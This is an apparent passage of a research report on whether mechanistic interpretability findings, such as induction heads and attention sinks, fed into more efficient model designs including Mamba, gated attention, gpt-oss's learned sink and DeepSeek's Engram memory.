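They lean towards caution because nobody can take back a published idea, and because a few findings will probably account for most of the benefit and harm. Their example is superposition, the way networks seem to store more concepts than they have neurons. A breakthrough there might make models far easier to understand, but might also cut the computation transformers need by a factor of ten.

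Even then, publishing might be right. Hobbhahn and Chan suggest that more efficient models that are also easier to understand could be better than equally capable ones built through scale and trial and error. But they expect that others would soon modify the new design in ways that made it harder to understand. Payor objected similarly in the comments that people who build a powerful AI from well-understood parts still may not understand the whole.

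These criteria are hard to use, mainly because researchers have to apply them before they know what others will do with a finding. Hobbhahn and Chan admit that this is often hard to predict, and advise less experienced researchers to ask someone senior. If the tech-tree commenter is right that the uses become clear only after years, senior people may not know either. The criteria still seem useful for easy cases, such as another example of a familiar circuit. Stephen Casper, another researcher who contributed an opinion, thought that when work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it at all. In 2025, Sharkey and colleagues still listed how to reduce the downside risks of interpretability research as an open question in the field.

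### Where the views part

Wache and Potts can both name designs that drew on induction heads, but these examples may not show that interpretability findings caused lasting gains. A sceptic could accept that every item on Potts's list is a real improvement and still doubt that the designers needed the finding, or that leading models still use the resulting designs.

Even lasting gains may not be large compared with ordinary progress. If other advances halve the cost of running a model every year, a finding that saves a further 10% is equivalent to slightly less than two months of progress. Soares and Bushnaq could accept that past gains were small, because they are concerned with what a much better understanding would allow.

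People also disagree about whether safety gains more than capability from the same work. Nanda thinks it does, and the tech-tree commenter thinks the benefits are roughly proportional. The commenter on Wache's post expects capability researchers to get more out of a shared finding, whatever its potential. For someone like Potts, who would count a better model as a success in itself, a large capability gain isn't necessarily a drawback, so agreeing about the facts would not end the dispute.

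Bereska and Gavves note that interpretability may need automation to keep up with larger models, and that this could enable AI systems to improve themselves rapidly. If AI agents can do a large amount of interpretability research, the field may no longer be small, and engineers could test many more of its findings in new designs. But the same agents could also work on capabilities directly, in which case interpretability might produce far more improvements without contributing a larger share of all capability gains.

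## Induction heads and the search for cheaper replacements for attention

Both sides of the dispute cite induction heads but usually say little about what designers did with them. The history begins with a safety-motivated study of transformers in 2022. Its connection to models that companies released in 2025 and 2026 is less clear.

### What an induction head does

If token B followed token A earlier in a text, and A now appears again, an induction head makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how it does this with the help of another attention head in an earlier layer. Take the text "red fox met blue jay red", with one token per word:

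| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | red | fox | met | blue | jay | red |
| Copied from the position before | – | red | fox | met | blue | jay |

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies each token into the position after it, which fills in the bottom row. In the later layer, the induction head at position 6 uses "red" as its query and the bottom row as its keys, and only position 2 matches. If that position scores 6 and the other five score 0, softmax gives it e⁶/(e⁶ + 5), or about 99% of the attention. The head then copies "fox" from position 2, which raises the probability of "fox" as the next token. The two heads don't use the words' meanings, so they also work on random tokens. One layer of ordinary attention isn't enough, because the induction head needs the previous-token head's output to find the match.

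Olsson and colleagues thought these heads might explain most in-context learning, a model's ability to predict a text better as it sees more of it. They measured this ability by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the loss on the 50th. Across 34 transformers, they found that models with more than one layer gain most of it in a short period early in training, just as induction heads form. When they changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of this gain shifted too. One such change mixed information from the previous token into each key, which let even a one-layer model learn induction. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models the evidence was mostly correlational.

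The finding has held up fairly well since. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three language models that were predicting artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference. Theorists are still working out how induction heads form. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) found that the training time needed for them to form in a simplified transformer grows with the square of the context length.

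### H3 and the missing abilities

State space models looked like a promising replacement for attention. They update their fixed-size state, h, with each new token:

h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t, and y_t = C h_t

x_t is the input for token t and y_t is the output. In the 2022 designs, the matrices A, B and C were the same for every token. Such a layer can easily learn to repeat the token from five steps ago, because that depends only on distance. It has trouble recalling the token that came after "red", which could be at any distance, because a token's content doesn't affect whether the layer stores it.

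In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) compared state space models with attention on two small tests. The induction test required the model to recall the token after a special marker. In the associative recall test, the model saw pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" followed by "a", and had to answer "2". Attention scored 100% on both tests. S4D, an existing state space design, scored 36% on induction and 86% on recall, while Gated State Spaces, another such design, scored 7% and 78%. Guessing would give 5% and 25%. Fu and colleagues concluded that state space models lacked the ability to remember the token that follows a particular event and to compare tokens across the text.

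They designed H3 to supply both. It combines two state space layers with multiplication:

output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are projections of the token vectors, as in attention, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The shift layer keeps a short record of recent tokens by moving every entry down one place at each step, so [a, b, c] becomes [0, a, b]. The diagonal layer can hold information for the rest of the text. In the example above, the shift layer delays "red" by one step, so it is available when "fox" arrives. Multiplying the two stores "fox" in the diagonal layer's memory. When "red" appears again, multiplying by Q retrieves "fox".

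The shift layer therefore does the job of the previous-token head. In their appendix, Fu and colleagues sketch how a two-layer transformer solves the recall test, and note that its first attention layer approximates the same shift matrix. This is unusually close to translating a circuit directly into an architecture.

H3 scored 100% on induction and 99.8% on recall. With about 125 million parameters, it reached a perplexity of 21.0 on web text, better than S4D (24.9) and Gated State Spaces (24.0) but slightly worse than a transformer (20.6). A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer, with 19.6. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces and two attention layers reached 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had failed the induction test. Adding attention to both designs shrank H3's lead from 3.0 points to 0.2. This matters for judging later models because most of the released ones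 are hybrids.

H3's main attraction was that the number of steps it needs grows as n log n with the length of the text, n, rather than as n², as in attention. For 8,192 tokens, ignoring constants, that is about 106,000 steps against 67 million. The saving in practice was much smaller, because state space models used graphics chips so inefficiently that they ran slower than attention despite needing fewer steps. Fu and colleagues had to write a new algorithm, FlashConv, to address this. With it, a hybrid model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text 2.4 times as fast as a transformer after a prompt of 1,536 tokens, and about 1.5 times as fast after one of 512. They based FlashConv on knowledge of hardware and used nothing from the research on induction heads.

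Among the designs in this line, the case that interpretability prompted the work is strongest for H3. Fu and colleagues based their tests on tasks that others had proposed as "a mechanistic basis for in-context learning", citing Olsson and colleagues. They also drew on linear attention, an older way to reduce the computation attention needs, and on earlier state space models. The finding by Olsson and colleagues seems to have prompted the shift layer and the tests, while most of the rest came from other work.

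### Hyena and a test that was too easy

Two months later, *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023) generalised H3. Hyena alternates multiplication with long convolutions, which are weighted sums over all earlier tokens, with weights that depend only on distance. A small network generates these weights, so the number of parameters does not grow with the length of the text.

Poli and colleagues chose their design using a larger set of tests that were "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and included recall, induction, counting and arithmetic. From these they identified three properties of attention worth keeping: its operation depends on the input, its parameter count does not depend on the text's length, and it can connect any two tokens. Interpretability clearly guided this design, though the formula extends H3's and borrows from fast algorithms for multiplying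 matrices.

At 335 million parameters, Hyena matched a transformer's perplexity with 20% less training compute. It ran twice as fast as highly optimised attention on 8,192 tokens and 100 times as fast on about 64,000. It also solved associative recall on texts of 131,000 tokens with 97% accuracy. These results looked like strong evidence that a layer that needs less compute than attention could do what induction heads do.

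Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) contradicted that impression within the year. In *Zoology*, they trained 17 language models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still trailed attention by up to 2.1 points of perplexity. They looked at tokens that complete a pair of words already seen in the text but rare in training, such as the second "Rice" in a passage about Tim Rice. These were 6.4% of all tokens but accounted for 82% of the gap, on average. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted them better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

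The old tests had missed this because each required only one lookup, always at the same position, with a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Real text often requires several lookups at different distances, with a vocabulary of many thousands. *Zoology* introduced a harder test with these features, called multi-query associative recall. Attention can solve it with vectors of a fixed length, whereas H3 and Hyena need longer vectors as the text grows. The induction-head research had therefore pointed designers to a real weakness, but the designers' own tests made it look solved.

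### Mamba and Based

Mamba gives a state space model the ability to choose what to remember. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let B, C and the step size of the state update depend on the current token. In the simplest case, this gives

h_t = (1 − g_t) h_(t−1) + g_t x_t

where g_t is a number between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from x_t. If g_t is near 0, the layer ignores the token and keeps its old state. If it is near 1, the layer discards the old state and stores the token. The matrices now change from token to token, which rules out the fast convolution methods of H3 and Hyena, so Gu and Dao wrote another algorithm for graphics chips.

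"Mamba: Linear-Time Sequence Modeling with Selective State Spaces" describes its selection mechanism as building on "intuition based on important synthetic tasks such as selective copy and induction heads". Selective copying requires a model to repeat certain tokens and ignore the filler between them. Adding selection to an older state space layer raised its accuracy on this task from 18% to 97%. On the induction test, Mamba trained on sequences of 256 tokens and made no mistakes on sequences of a million, while no other design tested worked beyond twice its training length. With about 3 billion parameters, Mamba matched transformers twice its size on standard language tests and generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

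Interpretability influenced Mamba less than it influenced H3. Gu and Dao use "induction heads" as the name of a test, and they don't base the layer's design on the two-head circuit. Selective copying came from research on recurrent networks, older models that also carry a state forward, and Gu and Dao note that the idea of a gate did too. But they built Mamba's block by simplifying H3's, so Mamba inherited some of interpretability's influence on H3. The finding about induction heads guided Mamba's design, but it is hard to argue that it had a larger role.

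The million-token result is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model only has to remember one token. A fixed-size state cannot hold an arbitrarily long passage. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* that any recurrent model that solves multi-query recall needs a state that grows at least in proportion to the length of the text. Designers can therefore use more memory to get better recall, but they cannot avoid the tradeoff entirely.

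Their own design, Based, combines two "well-known architectural building blocks". Linear attention drops the softmax, so the layer can add every key and value to a single table of fixed size instead of storing them all in a KV cache. This keeps some track of the whole text but is imprecise. Exact attention over a window of the last 64 tokens or so handles the precise comparisons nearby. They compared models of about 1.3 billion parameters, including on FDA, a test of finding facts in documents:

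| Model | Perplexity | Accuracy on FDA | Tokens generated per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 7.26 | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| Based | 7.43 | 24.4% | 24.3 |
| Mamba | 7.48 | 12.9% | 25.7 |

The transformer, Based and Mamba have nearly the same perplexity, but the transformer is about three times as accurate as Based at finding facts, and Based is almost twice as accurate as Mamba. The link Potts draws from induction heads to Based is real but indirect, because Based's designers worked from recall scores and state size, which they could measure without looking inside a model.

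### Looking inside the replacements

In 2025, Aryaman Arora (not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*), Rathi and colleagues, including Potts, used interpretability tools to study the replacements themselves. For *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, they trained small models of several designs on associative recall with 32 pairs and a vocabulary of 8,192. The best transformers gave the right answer a probability of 100%. Based reached 98.9%, Mamba 90.3% and Hyena 29.9%, while H3 never got above 2%. In the H3 paper, the model had scored 99.8%, but that test used a vocabulary of 10, which probably explains most of the difference.

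They then checked how the successful models did it. They replaced one key in the text with a wrong one, which ruined the answer, then restored the original activation at one position to see whether the correct answer came back. In a model that uses induction, restoring the activation at the value should bring the answer back, because an earlier layer has already stored the key there. This worked in transformers and Based. In Mamba, restoring the activation usually worked only at the final query, as if one layer did everything.

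Mamba also does the task in two steps. A short convolution before each state space layer mixes each token with the three before it. Mamba failed completely when the researchers shortened this convolution to cover only the current token, but it could learn the task when the convolution also covered one previous token. The convolution moves information about the key forward, like a previous-token head, and the state space layer then looks up the answer. In nine of the ten models that worked, the information went to the next key instead of the value, but the researchers still count this as induction. Hyena has a short convolution too, so having one is not enough.

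These were small models trained on artificial data, and a released model may work differently. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, offer some support from a 370-million-parameter Mamba trained on ordinary text. They had it complete sentences about who gave something to whom and found that the convolution in layer 39 of 48 shifts names one position forward, though they did not know why.

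H3's designers had included the shift layer on purpose. Gu and Dao describe it as a standard local convolution, and Mamba has a similar component, but they explain Mamba's success mainly by selection. If the 2025 result is right, the convolution is also partly responsible, and interpretability researchers explained this about two years after the design came out. The finding came too late to contribute to Mamba, but it could help someone decide which parts to keep in a successor.

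### Descendants in released models

Transformers still dominate, but several companies now sell or give away models that replace most of their attention layers. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids (October 2025) have nine layers of Mamba-2, Mamba's successor, for each attention layer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025) combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (September 2025) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear (October 2025) have three layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. Only a quarter of their layers need a growing KV cache, so the cache takes up about a quarter of the space it would if every layer used full attention. Alibaba kept this approach in Qwen3.5 (2026), alongside gated attention, a separate change to the remaining attention layers.

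The linear layers in the Alibaba and Moonshot models improve on those in Based. They keep a table S and update it with a version of the "delta rule":

S ← S + β(v − Sk)kᵀ

Here k is the new key, v is its value and β sets the size of the update. Sk is the value that the table currently returns for that key, so the layer corrects the old entry instead of adding a new one to it. Both designs also include short convolutions. Liquid AI uses them more heavily in LFM2 (July 2025), a family of small models for phones and laptops, in which 10 of the 16 blocks are gated short convolutions and the other 6 are attention.

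The companies mostly explain these choices by memory, speed and accuracy on long texts. Any influence from research on induction heads is usually visible only in the use of recall tests. For example, Moonshot's researchers tested their layer on multi-query associative recall before scaling it up. At most, the research helped guide the design of such models, indirectly through several earlier designs and alongside a great deal of ordinary engineering.

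It is also unclear how far the trend will go. The Chinese company MiniMax used linear attention in seven of every eight layers of MiniMax-01 (January 2025), then returned to full attention for M2 that October because its hybrids had done worse on complex reasoning at larger scale. The leading American labs don't publish their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether their best models use anything from this line of research. Chan's doubt that these gains would persist was too strong for open models and remains untested for closed ones.

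### Whether recall tests would have been enough

Designers could have used recall tests without knowing about induction heads. *Zoology* traces associative recall to 1969 research on memory, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper on neural networks. Researchers applied the delta rule to linear attention in early 2021. In September of that year, an automated search at Google produced Primer, a transformer with short convolutions after its queries, keys and values. Induction heads were first described three months later, so most of the parts in today's hybrids, or close relatives of them, existed before that description.

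Interpretability research mainly gave designers a reason to trust tests of recall. A score on a toy task with ten symbols is not obviously relevant to a language model, but Olsson and colleagues argued that the ability it measures might account for most in-context learning. According to Arora and colleagues, designers adopted recall as a tool "as a result" of such arguments.

But researchers can learn that recall is important without looking inside a model. *Zoology* got its 82% figure by sorting prediction errors on ordinary text. That analysis appeared 21 months after the induction-head paper, so interpretability might have saved roughly that much time. The saving could be smaller, because someone might have sorted the errors sooner if the toy tests had not made the problem look solved. It could also be larger, because the *Zoology* team already had reason to suspect recall. A saving of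 about a year seems plausible for the general direction of the research. H3's particular arrangement of layers might never have existed without the induction-head finding, but H3 did worst in the 2025 evaluation.

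## Attention sinks, gated attention and lookup memory in released models

Most of the new hybrids keep some full attention layers, and companies have altered those layers too. Some changes deal with attention sinks, the tokens that receive a large share of attention although they carry little meaning. DeepSeek has also added a set of tables called Engram, where a model can look up names and common phrases. Chan doubts that capability gains credited to interpretability last in leading models, and these ideas help to test that doubt because they are already in models that anyone can download.

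### Why attention needs somewhere to go

Many attention heads have a specialised job that rarely comes up. One head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes, and one in Llama 2 7B is mostly active on computer code. The rest of the time, such a head should ideally add nothing to the residual stream. Softmax makes this difficult because its output depends only on the differences between scores. If four tokens all score −3, each gets 25% of the attention, just as if they had all scored 3.

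Trained models get around this by giving a high score to a token whose value vector is close to zero. Suppose the first token scores 7 and 100 others score 0. The first token then gets e⁷/(e⁷ + 100), or about 92% of the attention, and each of the others gets less than 0.1%. Because the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head copies almost nothing. The first token is a convenient choice because every later token can attend to it.

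*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites the apostrophe and code heads as examples and proves that softmax models need sinks for some tasks. In the paper's task, a model must output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero everywhere else. Any one-layer softmax model that does this almost perfectly has to put nearly all its attention on the first token wherever there is no trigger. In a deeper model, at least one layer has to form a sink at some position. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't make the weights add up to one, can do the task without a sink. The task is artificial, but the proof suggests that sinks are often a sensible solution to a constraint rather than a fault in training.

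### Massive activations

Sinks are closely related to massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that a few activations are thousands of times larger than the rest. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, the median size was about 0.2 and the largest was over 2,000. A short sentence produced about 40,000 activations in that layer, and at most four were massive. These appeared only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

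When Sun and colleagues set those four activations to zero, the model's average accuracy on five standard tests fell from 69% to 37%, and its perplexity became too large to measure. When they replaced the four with their average values from other texts, almost nothing changed. The activations therefore seem to contain no information specific to the text. The model uses them as constants, and later layers direct most of their attention to the tokens that hold them. Sun and colleagues then trained models whose attention layers had an extra learned key and value to serve as constants, and these models didn't develop massive activations.

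Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the connection between massive activations and attention sinks more directly. In Llama 3 8B, they stopped the first layer's feed-forward block from adding anything to the first token, and neither the massive activations nor the sinks formed. This is good evidence that the massive activations cause the sinks in that model, although earlier results from Alibaba show that sinks can survive without such large activations.

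### How StreamingLLM used the finding

Xiao, Tian and colleagues named attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They wanted chatbots to run for days without an ever-growing KV cache. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens, fails badly. On the text of a book, Llama 2 13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held the last 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the last 1,020.

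The example with 100 tokens shows why. If the system discards the first token, the other weights must add up to one without it, so each rises from about 0.08% to 1%. Those tokens then contribute twelve times as much to the head's output, adding noise where the head should have contributed little. The same thing happens in many heads at once.

Xiao and colleagues found the cause by plotting attention in Llama 2 7B. Beyond the first two layers, heads throughout the model focused on the first token. To check whether the token's meaning mattered, they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity rose only from 5.40 to 5.60. Their method, StreamingLLM, therefore always keeps a few initial tokens and renumbers the positions in the cache to close the gap. It ran stably on texts of 4 million tokens and was up to 22 times as fast as recomputing the recent window for every new token.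 The example model from the start of this report uses half a megabyte of cache per token, so a cache of 1,024 tokens needs about half a gigabyte, however long the conversation lasts.

With StreamingLLM, a model can no longer use a token once it leaves the cache. The method therefore doesn't give the model a longer memory, and it suits a long-running assistant better than a search through a long document.

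This is one of the clearest cases in which looking inside a model led to an efficiency gain. The attention plots showed which tokens to try, though an engineer might have found the fix by trial and error. But the gain isn't a capability externality, because Xiao and colleagues set out to make models more efficient.

They also tested whether a model could be trained to need only one sink token. They trained three models with 160 million parameters, including an ordinary one and one with a learned placeholder token at the start of every training text. The model with the placeholder needed only that token to stay stable, whereas the ordinary model did best with two or more initial tokens. Their perplexities were 18.01 and 18.05 respectively, so the placeholder simplified the cache without noticeably improving predictions. The third model used "softmax-off-by-one", a 2023 proposal to add 1 to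 the denominator of softmax so that the weights can sum to less than one. It still needed extra initial tokens.

### A learned sink in gpt-oss

OpenAI used a more flexible version of this proposal in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. If z(s) is the score of token s, its weight is

a(s) = exp(z(s)) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(z(r)))

where the sum runs over all the tokens that the head can see, and b is a number that each head learns in training. Softmax-off-by-one is the special case b = 0. In the example with four tokens that all score −3, ordinary softmax gives them 100% of the attention between them. With b = 0 they get 17%, and with b = 2 they get less than 3%.

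The remaining share goes to b, which engineers call a sink logit. *Heads of Security* (2026), which adapts attention to resist malicious instructions hidden in text, explains that gpt-oss discards this share and doesn't rescale the other weights. A head can therefore contribute almost nothing without using a real token as its sink. Unlike the constants that Sun and colleagues tested, the sink logit has no value vector, so it can't supply a constant output. The models may still need massive activations to supply one.

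OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes the feature in one sentence, comparing it to off-by-one attention and attention sinks, and does not measure its benefit. Half of the layers in these models attend only to a window of 128 tokens, so they soon can no longer attend to the first token. Llama 2 broke down in much the same situation in the StreamingLLM experiments. A built-in sink would be a natural precaution, though this is an inference from the design and not a reason that OpenAI gives.

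The interpretability finding probably guided this choice. The learned sink adds one number per head, and the Chinese company Xiaomi has since used the same kind of sink in MiMo-V2-Flash.

### Qwen's gate

Alibaba's Qwen team gave each head a more direct off switch. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, change a head's output Y to

Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW)

X is the current token's vector as it enters the attention block, W is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Each entry of Y gets its own gate value. If a head's gate values are close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever it attended to. In the best version, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gates greatly reduced the output of most heads.

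Qiu and colleagues compared over 30 variants on mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters and dense models with 1.7 billion. They tried five positions for the gate, and found that it worked best on the output of each head, before the last matrix in the attention block. Gates on the queries or keys did much less. These results come from the larger models after training on 400 billion tokens; MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge:

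| Gate on the heads' output | Perplexity | MMLU | Attention on first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 58.79 | 46.7% |
| Separate value for every entry | 5.761 | 60.82 | 4.8% |
| One value per head | 5.792 | 60.05 | 7.3% |
| Same values for all heads | 5.801 | 60.06 | 30.1% |
| Values always above 0.5 | 5.900 | 60.05 | 45.1% |

The 201 million parameters added by the best gate don't explain its gain. Adding the same number of parameters as query heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953, and adding 400 million as experts lowered it only to 5.964. A gate with one value per head adds just 1.6 million parameters and works nearly as well as the best gate. The gates increased running time by less than 2%.

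The gate lowered perplexity by 4.4%, but the improvement may be smaller in models with more training. In a dense model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with narrower feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters equal, the gate lowered perplexity by only 0.8%, from 6.180 to 6.130. The gate also made training more stable. In one set of deeper dense models, training without a gate failed at the highest learning rate (the size of the steps by which training changes the weights), while the gated model reached its best perplexity there, 7.08. The ungated model had a perplexity of 7.36 at a lower rate.

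Gating helped most on long texts. Qiu and colleagues trained models on texts of up to 32,000 tokens, then extended their range to 128,000 by changing how they encode position. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long texts, the gated model scored 58.8 at 128,000 tokens and the ordinary one 31.7. Their scores at 32,000 tokens, before the extension, were nearly equal, at 79.8 and 79.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ordinary models rely on sinks to balance their attention and that the sinks adapt poorly to the new position encoding, but they have no rigorous explanation.

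### Whether the sink analysis came first

The Qwen team started from an experiment with Switch Heads, not from attention sinks. Switch Heads use a gate to choose between several experts inside each attention head. The team's introduction reports that most of the benefit remained when they reduced the number of experts to one, which left the gate nothing to choose between. This suggested that the gate was useful by itself. Gates were also familiar from recurrent networks and state space models, and another team had already put one on the output of attention in the Forgetting Transformer.

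By the researchers' own account, their analysis of attention sinks explained the gate after they had already seen how well it worked. They noticed that most gate values were close to zero, guessed that this would make a sink unnecessary, and then measured the attention on the first token.

Their results also suggest that removing the sink wasn't the main reason for the better perplexity. The gate with the same values for all heads left 30% of the attention on the first token but kept 85% of the improvement. The gate that stayed above 0.5 barely reduced the sink and still kept nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the nonlinear step that a gate adds between the value matrix and the output matrix. In ordinary attention, these are two linear steps in a row, which together can do no more than a single linear step. Normalising each head's output also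 adds a nonlinear step, and it lowered perplexity to 5.847 without any gate.

They also gated the values instead of the head's output. This shrank the largest activations from about 1,050 to 125 but left 30% of the attention on the first token. They concluded that sinks don't require massive activations. This conclusion is compatible with the Llama experiment by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, because models trained with a different design may produce sinks differently.

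However, the gate has an earlier link to interpretability, through an analysis of idle attention heads published two years before. In 2023, *Quantizable Transformers* found that heads trying to do nothing created extreme activations, which made quantisation harder, and added a similar gate to prevent this. It tested the gate on smaller models, including language models like BERT and image models. Qiu and colleagues call it the work most closely related to theirs. The Qwen team mainly added large-scale evidence that the gate improves predictions and training.

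The wider literature developed in a similar order. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 200 studies in *Attention Sink in Transformers* and found that researchers began exploiting sinks in 2023, studying their causes in 2024, and systematically removing them in 2025. Researchers still use these methods before they can fully explain them. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (November 2026) called the Qwen team's account of why the gate works "largely phenomenological". They found that the gate weakens some patterns more than others. Patterns closely tied to the sink kept about 74% of their strength after the gate, compared with 95% for patterns only weakly tied to it.

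Alibaba adopted the gate before this explanation appeared. The published abstract of *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* confirms that Qwen3-Next uses the best version of the gate. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes the same arrangement in Qwen3-Coder-Next, where the gated layers retrieve exact content that the linear layers struggle to retrieve. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the full attention layers of Qwen3.5 also use the gate.

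### How Engram looks things up

Engram, a memory for fixed phrases, is a larger change to the architecture, and its designers cite interpretability among their reasons for it. Cheng, Tian and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University proposed it for language models in January 2026. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, they argue that transformers waste their early layers on working out what common names refer to, although a table could supply the answer at once.

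Their main example comes from a 2024 interpretability paper on PatchScope, a method that gets a model to describe its own intermediate activations in words. The researchers applied it to the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". In the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, by layer 4 a royal title, and by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. It identified Diana only at layer 6. In a 30-layer model, a fifth of the layers would be used to look up a fact that never changes.

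Engram works in several steps:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters or a leading space. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as two short sequences, called n-grams.
3. A hash function turns each n-gram into a row number in a table of learned vectors. There are about 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, far too many for each to have its own row, so different n-grams sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses eight hash functions with separate tables for each length, because two n-grams are unlikely to collide in all of them.
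4. It joins the retrieved vectors into one vector, e, and computes a key, k = W_K e, and a value, v = W_V e.
5. A gate compares the key with the current activation vector, h, and decides how much of the value to add to the residual stream.

The gate is

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(k) / √d)

where d is the length of the vectors, norm rescales them, and the output is αv. This step is necessary because the table knows only the last few tokens. The same phrase can mean different things in different texts, and the row may hold information about an unrelated phrase that shares it. If the retrieved memory doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0. In the original version, a short convolution then mixes the results from nearby positions.

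The system retrieves the same number of rows for each token however large the tables are, so enlarging them adds almost no computation. It can also compute the row numbers as soon as it has the text, and fetch the rows from ordinary computer memory before the layer uses them. When Cheng and colleagues stored a table with 100 billion parameters this way, generation slowed by less than 3%.

### What the memory improved

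Cheng and colleagues compared two mixture-of-experts models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, 3.8 billion of them used per token. Both models were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. For the Engram model, they removed 17 of the 72 specialised experts in each layer and used those experts' parameters for memory instead.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
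| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

Reasoning improved by five points while PopQA, a test of factual recall, barely changed, even though a memory might be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the memory freeing layers for other work, and they used two interpretability tools to check that explanation.

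The first was the logit lens, which a pseudonymous author introduced on LessWrong in 2020. In the early layers, the Engram models' intermediate predictions were closer to their final predictions than the ordinary model's were. The second was centred kernel alignment, which measures whether inputs that have similar activations in one set also have similar activations in another. By this measure, layer 5 of the Engram model was most similar to about layer 12 of the ordinary model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the memory effectively makes the network deeper.

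Both results fit the explanation, but they don't prove that extra depth caused the better reasoning. The similarity test used the last tokens of named entities, where a table of names should help most. Similar activations can also serve different functions.

After its lookup memory was removed, a trained model kept only 29–44% of its performance on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. This shows that the model had stored facts in the memory tables. The test exaggerates the tables' value, though, because a model trained without them would have stored more facts elsewhere.

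### What interpretability contributed to Engram

The introduction to the Engram paper cites the studies of early layers as a reason for the design, so interpretability played a larger part in Engram than in Qwen's gate. But it cites other reasons first. Linguists had long known that much of language consists of fixed expressions, and simple n-gram models predicted these well long before transformers. Several teams had also added n-gram tables to neural networks, one as early as 2022. Someone could have proposed a better n-gram table without the studies of early layers.

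The findings about layers matter most for where to put the memory. Two recent designs placed their tables at the model's input, before any attention. If a model assembles names over its first few layers, a table should help most near the start, but the gate needs some context to weight what is retrieved. Cheng and colleagues tried every position in a 12-layer model. Layer 2 was best, with a loss of 1.770 compared with 1.808 for no memory, and the benefit shrank as they moved the table deeper. Splitting the memory between layers 2 and 6 was slightly better, at 1.768.

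This agrees with the interpretability studies, but a team that tries every layer will find the best one whatever it believes. We also can't tell from the introduction what first gave the team the idea. Interpretability seems to have guided the design and helped justify the expense of testing it, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it prompted the design.

### Engram at full size

DeepSeek (2026) put Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in two Engram modules. Each module handles n-grams of two, three and four tokens, with eight hash functions for each length, which makes 24 tables. Each table has about 16 million rows of 256 numbers, so each module holds about 98 billion parameters.

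DeepSeek kept the gate and the merging of similar tokens but dropped the short convolution, because the small gain didn't justify the added complexity. The modules are in layers 2 and 15, as in the 27-billion-parameter test model. The company says it chose these positions to balance memory use during training, and doesn't mention how models assemble names.

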